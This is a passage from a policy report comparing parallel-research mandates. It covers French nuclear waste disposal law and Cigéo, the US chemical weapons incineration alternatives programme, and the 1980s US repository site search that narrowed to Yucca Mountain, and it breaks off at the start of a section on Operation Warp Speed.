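After a national public debate, Parliament passed a second law on 28 June 2006, this time under a right-wing government. The law made reversible deep disposal the reference solution for waste that could not safely go near the surface. Disposal had to remain reversible for at least 100 years, so that later generations could change the plan and recover the waste. The law also continued research on all three tracks as complementary programmes, each with its own deadlines.

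| Track | Deadline in the 2006 Act | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Separation and transmutation | Choose a strategy in 2012; prototype reactor by 2020 | No prototype |
| Storage | New or larger facilities by 2015 | In use at La Hague, but no longer considered a final solution |
| Deep disposal | Start licensing by 2015; open in 2025 | Application filed in 2023; first waste expected around 2050 |

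The 2006 Act followed the assessment office's recommendations closely, except on funding. Bataille and Birraux had proposed a state fund, supplied by the waste producers, to support research on transmutation as well as disposal. Parliament instead left the producers in control of the money. The Act set a deadline for transmutation research but gave it no independent source of funds, and in 2011 the office complained that the industry was neglecting it for financial reasons.

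After the Act, the CEA began designing ASTRID, a sodium-cooled fast reactor that was supposed to meet the deadline. In 2019 the CEA dropped its plans to build it. Phénix had already closed, so France no longer had a fast reactor in which to test transmutation on a useful scale. As with Superphénix, a decision about reactors largely determined the future of transmutation research.

The scientific case for transmutation had also weakened. In 2013 IRSN, then the state's technical institute for nuclear safety, argued that the benefits of transmutation were small compared with the extra handling of highly radioactive material. In March 2026 an official committee on alternatives to disposal added that the fission products in a package of high-level waste, which transmutation would leave behind, take up 15 to 20 times as much volume as the minor actinides. It advised the government not to delay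 disposal while research continued. Amblard and Salmon now describe both transmutation and long-term storage as set aside.

### Cigéo in 2026

Cigéo, the planned repository near Bure, would hold 83,000 cubic metres of waste, about half of which already exists. Andra applied for permission to create it in January 2023. In November 2025 the nuclear safety authority, ASNR, found the application good enough for a public inquiry, but Andra must strengthen its safety case before the site opens, according to *Regulator approves safety case for French repository* (World Nuclear News).

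The public inquiry into Cigéo ran from May to July 2026 and drew 3,166 contributions, with 1,528 in favour and 1,548 against, according to La Gazette France's *Enquête publique Cigéo : L'avis favorable de la commission d'enquête*. Opponents had called the process a democratic masquerade and asked a court to postpone the inquiry, but they lost. The commissioners supported the project with two reservations. They wanted Parliament to review its reversibility every five years and the pilot phase to be limited to 6,000 packages. They also recommended further work on long-term storage.

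The official cost estimate has risen from €25 billion in 2016 to €33.4 billion, according to Boursorama's *Déchets nucléaires*, an AFP report from September 2026. Local businesses hope for a permit in 2027, but the state's environmental inspectorate, IGEDD, expects it in 2028. The first high-level waste would go underground in about 2080, and the site would close around 2150.

Parliament has less control over the permit than a reader of the 1991 law might expect. The permit will be a government decree. Until 2016 the government needed a further law before it could grant the permit. Parliament passed a law on reversibility that year, and its next required vote comes after the pilot phase, around 2060. It will vote once more before final closure.

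### Whether the other tracks were a cover

Some critics suspect that France had chosen disposal from the beginning, and that the other tracks made the choice look open. The 1991 law partly supports this suspicion. Eight of its fifteen articles deal with underground laboratories, while transmutation and storage get one line each. Andra's legal duties included designing and building disposal centres, and no agency had a similar duty for the other two tracks. The only outcome the law describes for the end of the research is a bill to authorize a repository.

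Events at Bure also support the suspicion. In the 1990s the assessment office said that hosting a laboratory did not mean hosting a repository, but in 2005 it linked the two. A community that had accepted a laboratory on the earlier assurance had good reason to feel misled, even if the geology was suitable.

Global Chance points out that La Hague continued to seal minor actinides in glass throughout the research, which put them out of reach of transmutation. The group argues that France should have left used fuel intact until it had compared all the options, and that the 2006 Act "tends to close the options". This is a strong point about parallel research in general, because a track can have money and scientists and still lose its purpose if the default option continues to operate and uses up the material the track needs.

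Parotte criticises the people judging the research. She credits the 1990 inquiry with opening up a programme that had considered only disposal. In her account, the office later began to filter the options and eventually became an advocate for the repository. It appointed Bataille to report on nuclear waste ten times. The one exception was a report in 2000 by Michèle Rivasi, a Green deputy, whom the office never asked to work on the subject again. Members from Meuse, where the repository would be, also helped to write later reports and the 2016 law. Parotte doubts that the office could still be neutral by the end, though she does not claim that the early research was a sham.

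The 2026 report raises a similar question. Maxime Amblard, who co-wrote it, is on leave from Framatome, a reactor builder, while he serves as a deputy, as the report discloses. Parliament may find such ties hard to avoid because most experts in the field have worked for the industry, but it could at least have changed its rapporteur more often.

The office replies that the alternatives lost on their merits. Amblard and Salmon write that the alternatives were not necessarily decoys, but that neither can realistically replace disposal. Andra argued similarly in *Lessons learnt from the 15 years experience of the French case* (2007) that researchers had studied the alternatives thoroughly before the government submitted the 2006 bill. Andra builds the repository, so its claim alone is weak evidence. The evaluation commission's findings are stronger evidence. The office relied on those findings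 and the CEA's when it concluded in 2001 that storage could only be temporary, even though the CEA ran the storage track and had an interest in its success.

The spending also counts against the idea of a cover, since a government that wanted only the appearance of a choice would hardly have put about €70 million into each of three tracks in a single year. The office pressed for more storage research in 1996 and complained in 2011 that transmutation had been neglected. The main objections to the alternatives are physical, since transmutation leaves most of the waste behind and a storage building needs maintenance whoever is in power.

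Those same objections point to a more serious flaw in the mandate. If neither alternative could replace disposal, the three tracks were never competing to solve the same problem. Parliament could have seen this early on. Bataille had already asked in his 1996 report whether transmutation was an alternative to burial or a complement to it, and nobody has ever expected a storage building to last for hundreds of thousands of years. The alternatives could still be useful as insurance against the failure of disposal. If the clay at Bure had proved unsuitable, long-term storage would have given France a century or more to look for another site.

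The main uncertainty was whether the rock at a given site would contain the waste. Parallel research on clay and granite would have tested this directly, and the law's plural "laboratories" suggests that Parliament wanted something similar. France instead continued research on three broad methods but kept only one site for the method most likely to be used.

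## The 1996 US order to find alternatives to burning chemical weapons

In 1996 the US Congress ordered a search for alternatives to incinerating the chemical weapons at two Army depots, Blue Grass in Kentucky and Pueblo in Colorado. Unlike the three French tracks, these alternatives were rivals, because each had to do the same job. The programme found a method that worked, and workers destroyed the last weapon in July 2023, eleven years after the rest of the US stockpile was gone. By then the cost had grown to more than three times the first estimate.

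### Why the Army chose incineration

The United States once had about 31,000 tons of chemical agents at nine sites, mainly the nerve agents sarin and VX, which can kill within minutes, and mustard, which blisters the skin. Blue Grass and Pueblo stored assembled weapons, which contain explosives as well as a chemical agent. These are harder to destroy than agent in a tank because a plant has to open each one without setting it off. Blue Grass also had nearly 70,000 M55 rockets, which could ignite by themselves in storage.

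In the 1970s the Army tried both burning and chemical neutralization at an arsenal in Colorado. Neutralization had several drawbacks, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Chemical Weapons Destruction* (1994), and in 1981 the Army chose incineration. An incinerator could deal with the whole weapon, including the explosives, metal parts and packing materials. The first full plant, on Johnston Atoll, destroyed 99.9999997% of the agent fed into it, compared with about 99.997% for a typical commercial hazardous-waste incinerator. The Environmental Protection Agency considered the plant's organic emissions the cleanest of any incinerator in the country.

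Federal law prohibited moving the weapons across the country, so the Army planned to build an incinerator at every depot, including Blue Grass and Pueblo, where people lived nearby. Opponents feared that the emissions would cause cancer, birth defects, and respiratory and neurological disease. They had some grounds for concern, since research had linked dioxins and furans to cancer, but scientists were still debating whether incineration caused these illnesses. The plants also had accidents. GAO told Congress that maintenance work at Johnston Atoll in March 1994 released about 12 milligrams of agent, which exceeded EPA standards but injured nobody.

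Army studies found that the danger from storing the weapons was very small but far greater than the danger from disposing of them, and that it would grow as the weapons aged. Delaying disposal to look for a cleaner method would therefore expose the same residents to the danger of storage for longer.

### How immature the alternatives were

In 1994 GAO reviewed eight alternatives and concluded that all were more than a decade from full operation. A new technology would need one or two years of laboratory work, half a year of conceptual design, about five years for a pilot plant, three for a demonstration, and five to build and prepare the final plant. Allowing for work already done, GAO expected the alternatives to be ready between 2007 and 2011. None could destroy a whole weapon by itself; neutralization, for example, treated only the chemical agent. Most of the companies involved could not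 give a rough cost estimate.

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, was more hopeful. It thought some alternatives could be ready in five to seven years if the stages overlapped, for instance if the demonstration plant was built while the pilot plant was still running. GAO doubted that regulators would allow this, and warned that developing several technologies could greatly increase the cost if problems arose. The work took longer than even GAO had expected. The main plant at Pueblo started work in 2016 and the one at Blue Grass in 2020.

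The Army was already studying neutralization for two other sites, in Maryland and Indiana, which held agent in bulk containers without explosives. GAO reported in 1995 that the Army expected to spend $224 million on this research. Congress still had to decide what to do about the assembled weapons.

### What the two laws required

Congress passed two laws in September 1996. Public Law 104-201, the authorization, ordered an assessment of alternatives to incineration in coordination with the National Research Council. It provided for a pilot programme only if the Secretary of Defense decided to continue with one of them. Public Law 104-208, the appropriation, removed that choice by setting aside $40 million solely to "identify and demonstrate not less than two alternatives" to incineration, according to the text reproduced by Justia, a legal website.

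The phrase "not less than two" suited a field with many candidates and no favourite, because Congress did not have to pick from GAO's list and the programme could test more than two if it could fund them.

The rule about the programme's manager addressed a conflict of interest. The officials in charge of incineration had a schedule and a budget to protect, and a successful alternative would show that two of their plants were unnecessary. But the rule excluded only people who were or had been in "direct or immediate control" of incineration, so the manager did not have to be an outsider. The department appointed Michael Parker, the technical director of an Army chemical command, according to the National Research Council's *Evaluation of Demonstration Test Results of Alternative Technologies for Demilitarization* (2000).

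Congress strengthened the rule in 1998 by requiring the manager to act independently of the incineration programme and report to an under secretary of defense. When the research ended, the same office took charge of building, running and eventually closing the two plants, and this arrangement remained in the U.S. Code. If the rule had covered only the research, Congress might have given the winning technology to the officials who had preferred incineration.

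The freeze on building incinerators at Blue Grass and Pueblo resembled France's effective bar on a repository. It covered only these two depots, which held about a tenth of the stockpile, so the Army could continue building incinerators in Alabama, Arkansas and Oregon. The appropriation also prohibited spending on even a study of moving assembled weapons to another storage site. This ruled out sending Kentucky's weapons to an incinerator in another state, which might have been the cheapest solution.

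### Neutralization and the liquid it leaves

Neutralization destroys the agent through hydrolysis, a reaction with water that splits its molecules. The plant opens the munition, drains it and mixes the agent with hot water, or with sodium hydroxide solution if it is a nerve agent. Sodium hydroxide can also break down the explosives. The process produces a large amount of liquid called hydrolysate, which is much less dangerous than the agent but still needs treatment as hazardous waste.

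In biotreatment, microbes digest the organic compounds in this liquid, much as they do in a sewage works. Supercritical water oxidation uses heat and pressure instead. Above about 374°C and 220 times atmospheric pressure, water is no longer an ordinary liquid or gas, and oxygen and organic compounds mix into it easily. They react to form mainly carbon dioxide, water and salts. The mixture can corrode the reactor, and the salts can block it. The National Research Council had pointed out both problems by 1993, according to a fact sheet from IHPA, an association concerned with pesticide waste.

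### How the programme chose

Parker's office involved the public before it asked companies for proposals. It hired the Keystone Center, a neutral mediator, to convene a 35-member group called the Dialogue, which included residents, state regulators, tribal representatives, national campaigners and defence officials. In July 1997 the group agreed by consensus on three sets of criteria, according to a 1999 report from the National Academies, the Council's parent body. The first set screened out proposals that lacked basic test data or amounted to incineration. The second was for choosing which technologies to demonstrate, based on effectiveness, safety, health and environmental effects, and business factors. The third was for judging whether a technology was ready for a full-scale plant, and included lifetime cost.

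Four members of the Dialogue, with a consulting firm paid by the programme, also signed confidentiality agreements, read the companies' proprietary information and took part in the department's evaluations without a vote. Officials made the final selection, but it was hard for them to claim that residents would not understand the evidence.

Twelve companies submitted proposals in September 1997, and seven passed the first screening. Each of the seven received $60,000 to fill gaps in its data. Six then received $150,000 each to plan a demonstration, and the department found all six technically acceptable. The manager delayed the announcement to look for more money, but the department still had enough to test only three.

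| Lead company | Main method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parsons–AlliedSignal | Neutralization, then biotreatment | Tested in 1999, passed |
| General Atomics | Neutralization, then supercritical water oxidation | Tested in 1999, passed |
| Burns and Roe | Plasma arc, an electrically heated gas | Tested in 1999, not continued |
| AEA Technology | Oxidation with silver ions in nitric acid | Tested in 2000, went on to engineering design |
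| Lockheed Martin and partners | Neutralization, supercritical water oxidation and treatment with hydrogen gas | Tested in 2000, went on to engineering design |
| Teledyne-Commodore | Reaction with electrons dissolved in ammonia | Tested in 2000, not continued |
| ARCTECH | Neutralization with humic acid and a strong base | Rejected in 1998 |

The second round took place because Congress ordered the programme to test the three technologies that had missed out, under the same rules and with the same role for citizens, according to the National Research Council's *Evaluation of Demonstration Test Results of Alternative Technologies for Demilitarization* (2001). The tests ran from July to September 2000. Neither plant ended up using the silver or ammonia methods, so the second round changed little, but it did ensure that a shortage of money had not eliminated a better technology.

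The two packages that passed the first round both began with neutralization, as did four of the original seven. The two packages satisfied the order for two alternatives, but a serious problem with neutralization would have made both fail. That risk was probably small because the Army had used the process before. Most of the technical doubts were about treating the hydrolysate, the liquid waste from neutralization, which the two packages treated differently.

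The tests were small. Congress had not defined "demonstration", so the manager chose to test only the least proven steps of each process. *Environmental Management of Assembled Chemical Weapons Assessment Program* (Templin, Frey and Mohrman, 1999) explains that environmental rules also limited the scale. Tests on up to 1,000 kilograms of agent could proceed without a full permit if the states agreed, while a permit might have taken a year or more, so the programme planned its demonstrations to fit this limit. For the first round the Army produced about 5,700 gallons of hydrolysate, but the Blue Grass plant was later expected to have 6.1 million gallons to treat, according to the National Academies.

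### What the National Research Council contributed

The Council already had a committee overseeing incineration. At the manager's request, it formed a separate one for the alternatives, so the programme's reviewers were independent, like the programme itself. The new committee visited the companies and assessed all seven packages, including those the department had eliminated. To meet its publication date, it had to stop collecting data in March 1999, before the first test results arrived. It reviewed those results in a supplement the next year.

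The committee decided not to rank the packages or compare them with incineration, reasoning that Congress had asked only whether alternatives could work. This was a fair reading of the 1996 law. However, the 1998 law required the department to consult the Council on whether an alternative was as safe and cost-effective as incineration, and the Council's later reviews excluded cost and schedule. The Council had the most technical expertise of the evaluators, but it never made the comparison that mattered most for the decision.

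The department chose neutralization and biotreatment for Pueblo in 2002. In 2003 it chose neutralization for Blue Grass and planned to treat the liquid with supercritical water oxidation. In 2002 the Council had written, in a passage that IHPA quotes, that building and testing a full-scale reactor for supercritical water oxidation was "the next logical step".

### What failed at full scale

Supercritical water oxidation was never used as planned. Tests before the reactors went to Blue Grass showed that they destroyed the organic compounds, but the National Academies listed corrosion of the reactor liner among the remaining issues. In August 2020 the programme decided not to use the system and to send the hydrolysate elsewhere, according to the Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report* (2022). The report does not give a reason, but it may have been corrosion. The hydrolysate went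 to a commercial hazardous-waste plant near Port Arthur, Texas. In 1996 the Council had recommended off-site treatment for similar waste from Indiana, but the Army had preferred to develop supercritical water oxidation.

The main neutralization plant at Blue Grass also could not process the mustard shells, because the agent in many of them had turned solid. The programme installed a detonation chamber and destroyed all 15,492 shells in it, according to the *Blue Grass Chemical Agent-Destruction Pilot Plant Overview* (2026) from PEO ACWA, the office that now runs the programme. Pueblo used similar equipment for mortar rounds and damaged shells. Biotreatment worked at Pueblo, although PEO ACWA's *Pueblo Chemical Agent-Destruction Pilot Plant Overview* (2026) notes that some of Pueblo's hydrolysate also went to Texas.

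Congress had made these changes easier in 2013 by expressly allowing the department to consider explosive destruction and other ways of treating the liquid. Like the Manhattan Project, the programme ended up combining several methods. If the law had held it strictly to its chosen technology, it would have been left with shells it could not open.

### Dates and costs

The table compares the two depots with the seven other sites. The figures for Pueblo and Blue Grass are estimates from December 2022 and include closing the plants. None of the costs are adjusted for inflation.

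| | Pueblo | Blue Grass | Seven other sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent destroyed (US tons) | 2,613 | 523 | About 28,000 |
| Last weapon destroyed | June 2023 | July 2023 | By January 2012 |
| Cost ($ billion) | 6.9 | 7.4 | 15.4 |
| Cost per ton ($ million) | 2.6 | 14.2 | About 0.55 |

The two depots together cost $14.3 billion, up from a first official estimate of $4.5 billion in 2003. PEO ACWA expects the plants to finish closing in fiscal year 2028, according to its *Program Executive Office, Assembled Chemical Weapons Alternatives Overview* (2026).

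Destroying the agent at Pueblo and Blue Grass cost about eight times as much per ton as at the other sites, but this exaggerates the extra cost of avoiding incineration. Blue Grass had a fifth as much agent as Pueblo and still cost more, so much of the expense must be the fixed cost of having a plant. The incinerator in Utah could spread that cost over more than 13,000 tons. Two of the seven other sites also used neutralization, though on bulk agent, which is simpler to treat.

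Incineration also had large overruns. In 1994 the Army expected the whole programme to cost $8.6 billion and to destroy the entire stockpile by 2003. Destroying 90% of the weapons took until 2012 and cost $15.4 billion.

However, the alternatives cost more than incineration. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Chemical Demilitarization–Assembled Chemical Weapons Alternatives Program* (2018) says that neutralization plants are more complex than incinerators and need more materials and labour. It also blames poor management. For example, the programme paid its contractors about $23 million to correct faulty work, which officials defended as an allowable cost. In 2006, 2010 and 2017, costs grew enough that the law required the department to report the increases to Congress.

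Because of the delays, the United States also broke an international commitment. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which it ratified in 1997, required it to destroy its stockpile by April 2007. It obtained an extension to April 2012, and the other seven sites finished three months before that deadline. Blue Grass and Pueblo missed it by more than eleven years, but they met a later commitment to finish by September 2023.

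### Whether the mandate succeeded

The programme met the literal requirements of the 1996 law. It demonstrated six alternatives when the law required two, and neutralization later destroyed most of the weapons at both depots. It also gave residents a real part in the choice, and both states granted the plants' permits. Supporters can reasonably argue that incinerators would have faced years of resistance. By 1997, GAO listed public concern about incineration among the main reasons for rising costs and delays.

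It is less clear that opposition would have stopped the incinerators. The Army also needed state permits in Alabama, Arkansas and Oregon, and it finished burning the weapons in all three by January 2012. If Kentucky and Colorado had burned theirs too, the weapons would probably have been gone about a decade sooner. Residents avoided the emissions they feared, but lived beside the stockpile for longer. The danger was real, because by 2022 some of the rockets at Blue Grass had deteriorated so much that they were riskier to process in the main plant.

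The alternatives failed both the cost and timing tests that Congress set in 1998. Officials had to apply these tests to forecasts, before anyone had built a plant, and the forecasts were badly wrong.

Most of the delay came after the parallel research had ended. The search took about six years, from appointing the manager to choosing a technology for each depot. The main plant at Pueblo began work another fourteen years later, and the one at Blue Grass nearly seventeen years later. Testing a few more technologies was never the main expense, since the original $40 million for research was less than 0.3% of what the two depots eventually cost.

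The mandate is still partly to blame, because it encouraged quick, small tests of technologies that would later have to run for years. Larger tests would have delayed the choice and required more money and full permits, but they might have shown whether supercritical water oxidation was practical before the programme built reactors for Blue Grass that it decided not to use.

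## The US search for a nuclear waste site, 1982 to 1987

In 1982 the US Congress ordered detailed studies of several possible burial sites for nuclear waste, in different kinds of rock, a comparison that France never made. In 1987 Congress ended all the studies except the one at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, before anyone had dug a test shaft at any of the three finalists. The Yucca Mountain repository never opened, and as of 2026 the government is looking for a site elsewhere.

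### What the 1982 Act required

The US Congress's *Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982* (1983) required the Department of Energy to nominate at least five sites for a first repository and recommend three of them by January 1985. The department then had to characterize all three by drilling, sinking exploratory shafts and testing the rock underground. The President could recommend one for construction only after this was done, and had to do so by March 1987. That left about two years for work that the department later expected to take five to seven.

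The department also had to recommend sites in different kinds of rock, but only "to the extent practicable". The U.S. Code set a firmer rule for a separate underground test facility. At least two of its candidate sites had to be in different rock types, and at least one had to be in rock other than salt.

The department had to nominate five sites for a second repository by July 1989, at least three of them new. The first repository could hold no more than 70,000 metric tons of spent fuel until the second one opened. This cap gave the first host state some assurance that another state would share the burden, although building the second repository would need a further vote.

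The Act ordered the department to "continue and accelerate" research on means of permanent disposal other than a repository, but set no method, deadline or budget. This research depended on separate appropriations, while the site search could draw on the Nuclear Waste Fund, which collected a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour from the owners of nuclear fuel.

It was also unclear whether the search had to produce a backup site. The department thought one suitable site out of three would be enough, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which would license the repository, and several states questioned this. In 1985 GAO warned that without backup sites, a successful lawsuit or a state's objection could cause a major setback. A governor could veto a site, though both houses of Congress could override the veto.

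### The three finalists

On May 28, 1986, the President approved three sites for detailed study. The department had also nominated Richton Dome in Mississippi and Davis Canyon in Utah but did not recommend them, according to the OCRWM Bulletin's *Site-Specific Work for Second Repository Postponed Indefinitely*. The doubts in the table come mainly from GAO's *Quarterly Report on DOE's Nuclear Waste Program as of September 30, 1987* (1987).

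| Site | Rock | Main technical doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, Nevada | Tuff, formed from volcanic ash | Earthquakes, and faults that could carry water |
| Hanford, Washington | Basalt, formed from lava | Groundwater, natural gas, and rock under stress |
| Deaf Smith County, Texas | Salt | Shafts could contaminate two aquifers above the site |

Washington State proposed looking for fatal flaws at Hanford first. Its officials thought seismic surveys costing less than $10 million could show whether groundwater or gas ruled out the site. They also suggested angled drilling, at a similar cost, to find suspected faults. The Department of Energy paid $20,000 to plan the surveys but doubted any simple set of experiments could settle these questions. Its draft plans for the three sites included no formal point for deciding whether to drop one.

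GAO thought the start of shaft construction was a natural point for that decision, since the shafts made up 15% to 20% of the cost of each study. An early test would have cost little compared with the whole study, and might have given Congress a technical reason to stop studying a site. Instead, Congress had to choose with most of the evidence still missing.

### The halt to the second repository

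Officials had planned to put the second repository in the eastern half of the country. In early 1986 they identified possible sites in crystalline rock, such as granite, in Georgia, Maine, Minnesota, New Hampshire, North Carolina, Virginia and Wisconsin, according to the NRC. But Energy Secretary John Herrington postponed the eastern search indefinitely on the day the President approved the three western finalists. GAO (1986) listed the department's reasons, which included falling forecasts of spent fuel, progress on the first repository and high costs.

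The department also had a political reason, according to internal papers described in the Los Angeles Times' *Politics Affected Nuclear Waste Site Decision, Papers Indicate*. It had compared at least six courses of action and chosen one that "would give a great deal of political benefit to DOE" in the East. The papers also predicted a severe backlash in the West. Edward Markey, the Massachusetts congressman who released them, called them proof that the department had put politics before science.

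Thirteen senior members of Congress from both parties soon prepared a letter accusing Herrington of violating the Act and upsetting its "delicate and carefully considered balance", according to Exchange Monitor's *Congressmen Question DOE Authority to Stop 2nd Round HLW Site Work* (1986). GAO concluded that missing the 1989 deadline would break the law, but that the law set no penalty. When Congress did not approve the halt, the department formally resumed the search in October 1987, beginning with a review of 60,000 public comments.

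The falling forecasts were a weak reason to stop. GAO reported in 1988 that existing plants and defence programmes would produce up to 105,000 metric tons of waste, still well above the first repository's cap of 70,000. The department's better argument was that the country would not reach the cap for many years.

### Costs and the 1987 amendments

In 1981 the Department of Energy expected to spend $60 million to $80 million on each site study. By 1987 its estimate for all three studies was $4.1 billion, roughly twenty times the original total, according to GAO's *Information on Cost Growth in Site Characterization Cost Estimates* (1987). With future inflation included, the estimate was $5.8 billion. Most of the increase came from work that the first estimates had left out, including exploratory shafts, more technical tests and grants to states and Native American tribes. The schedule had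 also grown by three years.

Western members of Congress, angry that the search in the east had been halted, cut the programme's budget and blocked shaft construction for a year. By the autumn of 1987, Congress was considering several proposals. A House bill would have suspended the search while a commission reviewed it, and appointed a negotiator to find a willing state or tribe. A Senate bill would have had the department choose a preferred site by January 1989 and study only that site in depth. The department opposed a suspension but supported studying the sites one at a time.

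House and Senate negotiators met in private that December to settle the matter in a large budget bill. Members from Texas and Washington got their own states removed from consideration, and nobody from Nevada was in the room, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Twenty-five years later, 'Screw Nevada' bill elicits strong feelings* (2012). Congress passed the bill on December 22.

The amendments, in the U.S. Code's *Redirection of Nuclear Waste Program*, gave the department 90 days to end site work everywhere except Yucca Mountain. The department could not study specific sites for a second repository unless Congress voted to allow it. Congress would also have to specifically approve any return to Hanford or Deaf Smith, even if Yucca Mountain proved unsuitable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada May Get Nuclear Waste Dump* (1987). The negotiators cut the aid for Nevada from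 the $100 million proposed by the Senate to $10 million a year at first and $20 million a year once the repository was operating. Nevada would receive the money only if it gave up its veto.

### What happened to the other rocks

The department had spent $406 million on the basalt project and $449 million on the salt project since 1983, according to GAO's *Termination of Activities at Two Sites Proceeding in an Orderly Manner* (1989). Staff completed their reports and stored project records and rock samples. Contractors planned to cut their workforce on the two projects from 1,460 to 179 within a year.

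Congress also gave the department six months to stop funding research into whether crystalline rock could hold a repository, under a provision sponsored by Maine's senators, George Mitchell and William Cohen. The provision ended a $65 million drilling project with Canada early and halted six American projects that together cost only $1.5 million, as Mervis reported in *Congressional Muscle Crushed Work On Earth's Crust*. The department continued some work on crystalline rock because it was useful for Yucca Mountain, according to GAO's *DOE Has Terminated Research Evaluating Crystalline Rock for a Repository* (1989).

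The amendments added possible grounds for rejecting any future site in crystalline rock, including "seasonal increases in population", according to the U.S. Code. This would have helped a state with many summer visitors, such as Maine.

### Whether the reason was cost or politics

There was a reasonable case for studying only Yucca Mountain. The department had ranked it first, and the journalist Luther Carter argued in *US Nuclear Waste Program at an Impasse* (1987), an article for the magazine Resources, that it had the fewest conflicts over land and water. It was in a remote desert, on the edge of a nuclear weapons test site, and the waste would lie above the water table. Finishing the other two studies would have cost about another $3.2 billion, while closing them down cost about $116 million. Given those costs, studying the sites one at a time made sense if the country could wait.

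A government that examines sites one at a time needs another site ready in case the first one fails. NRC staff warned that the country might end up with a site it could not license. As a cheap safeguard, Carter suggested examining a second site in Nevada but digging the expensive shafts and tunnels only at Yucca Mountain. Congress could also have paused work at Hanford and Deaf Smith and let the department resume it if Yucca Mountain failed.

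Nevada's governor, Richard Bryan, called the deal a "legislative atrocity" and said it proved the government had chosen Nevada in advance. Al Swift, a congressman from Washington State, largely agreed about the process. He was glad that Hanford had been dropped but warned that his state could be next when "somebody decides to gang up on a small state". The 1988 elections may also have played a part. The Texas Observer (1988) reported that members thinking about the elections wanted quick action as support grew in the House for an 18-month moratorium.

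Cost probably explains why Congress stopped paying for three studies at once, and the department's ranking was a fair reason to keep Yucca Mountain. But Congress also made the other sites very hard to reopen, ended inexpensive research on granite and reduced Nevada's compensation. Neither cost nor the ranking explains these provisions, which make more sense as protection for other states.

The savings were also smaller than the nearly $4 billion that Time reported. According to GAO, by 1991 the department expected the study of Yucca Mountain alone to cost $6.3 billion, more than the 1987 estimate for all three sites. Congress probably still saved money, because the estimates for the other two sites might have risen as well.

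### US disposal in 2026

Harry Reid, Nevada's newest senator in 1987, later became majority leader. He used his position to cut the Yucca Mountain project's budget and place allies in key posts, and he supported Barack Obama for president after Obama promised to stop the project. From 2009 the Obama administration proposed no money for Yucca Mountain and tried to end the licensing process, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Developments Relating to Nuclear Waste Storage and Disposal*. The government had spent roughly $11 billion on the project by then.

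One state's objections had stopped the programme and there was no backup, as GAO had warned in 1985. Keeping three sites might not have prevented this. Different types of rock protect against a geological surprise, but Texas and Washington had also resisted the repository, so all three sites faced state opposition.

Yucca Mountain is still the designated site in federal law, but its licensing is on hold and it has no opening date, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *America's Nuclear Waste Impasse*. In August 2026, Nevada's senators planned a bill to rule it out permanently. In *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal*, Portuondo (2026) described the bill as consistent with the White House's plan.

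The Department of Energy now asks states to volunteer as hosts for nuclear waste. In July, five states signed preliminary agreements to explore hosting a large complex for making, reprocessing and disposing of nuclear fuel, according to the department's *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses*. By early December only Tennessee, Oklahoma and Utah remained, according to WPLN News's *Tennessee remains in running for U.S. nuclear waste site* (2026). The department says a complex could bring up to $50 billion in investment, far more than Congress offered Nevada in 1987, but commissioners in three of the Tennessee counties under consideration have voted against it. More than 90,000 tons of spent fuel sit at 80 sites around the country, which is already more than the 1982 cap would have allowed at a finished Yucca Mountain.

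### Cohen and Noll on why Congress narrows too early

In *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), the economists Linda Cohen and Roger Noll and their colleagues offered a general explanation for why Congress handles uncertain technology badly. They studied six federal programmes: a supersonic airliner, communications satellites, the space shuttle, the Clinch River nuclear reactor in Tennessee, synthetic fuel from coal, and solar cells. "Pork barrel" is an American term for public spending that politicians steer to their own districts.

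In their account, small experiments bring few jobs and therefore few votes, while a large demonstration project brings contracts to many districts, so politicians hurry through the research to reach the demonstration. Once construction starts, those districts would lose their contracts if the project were cancelled, so Congress keeps paying even after the results disappoint. An earlier paper, *The Political Economy of Government Programs to Promote New Technology* (1983), adds that supporters then redefine the programme's goals to play down its original commercial purpose.

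Clinch River is their clearest example. The plant was meant to demonstrate a breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses. The case for it rested on fast-growing demand for electricity, scarce uranium and a booming nuclear industry. All three assumptions had failed by 1975, Cohen told Michaud in *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*, but the government continued the project for another eight years. As costs rose, officials cut smaller research projects on breeder technology to pay for the plant.

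Cohen judged that only the satellites were clearly worth their cost, though she also counted the solar cells as a technical success. She judged the other four to be failures because the government did not change course when the results were disappointing. She did not fault them for losing money, since an experiment can reasonably have disappointing results.

Yucca Mountain fits part of this argument. Congress committed to one large project before the underground tests, stopped research elsewhere and kept funding the project for two decades as its cost grew. But Cohen and Noll describe politicians who compete to win projects, and in 1987 members of Congress were trying to keep the waste site out of their states. Nevada's delegation led the campaign to end the work, even though the state stood to gain most of the jobs.

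A broader version of the theory, in which legislators give more weight to gains and losses in their own districts than to the national result, fits better. A research track with few local supporters or a powerful local opponent would then be at risk, whatever its technical merits.

The theory better explains why bad projects survive than why Congress chooses them, since the 1983 paper concludes that commercial technology projects are relatively unattractive as pork when they begin. Six large programmes cannot show how common the pattern is, and two of the six produced good technology. When the National Academies reviewed civilian technology programmes, they looked for the conditions in which government and industry had worked together successfully, and proposed ways to strengthen federal support.

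Fear of failure could produce similar behaviour even without pork-barrel spending. The Cato Institute's *R&D Boondoggle* points out that supporters may be reluctant to let individual projects fail because opponents would use the failures against the whole programme. The same fear would discourage a manager from closing a weak track.

The chemical weapons programme is only a partial counterexample. Congress ordered additional small tests but later kept paying for the two plants despite their overruns, much as Cohen and Noll would expect.

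Cohen proposed separating science from technology development because competition for money is sharpest within a single budget. That separation might have protected the breeder research from Clinch River's overruns, but it would not have saved the work at Hanford and Deaf Smith, which Congress ended by law.

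## Operation Warp Speed and the Covid-19 vaccines

Operation Warp Speed was the US government's programme to develop, manufacture and deliver Covid-19 vaccines. It began in May 2020 as a partnership between the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Defense. It backed six vaccines at once, and regulators authorized two of them within seven months. Congress supplied the money and a broad goal, but officials decided which technologies to fund and how many. No law required them, or later officials, to fund a range of technologies.

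### What Congress said about technology

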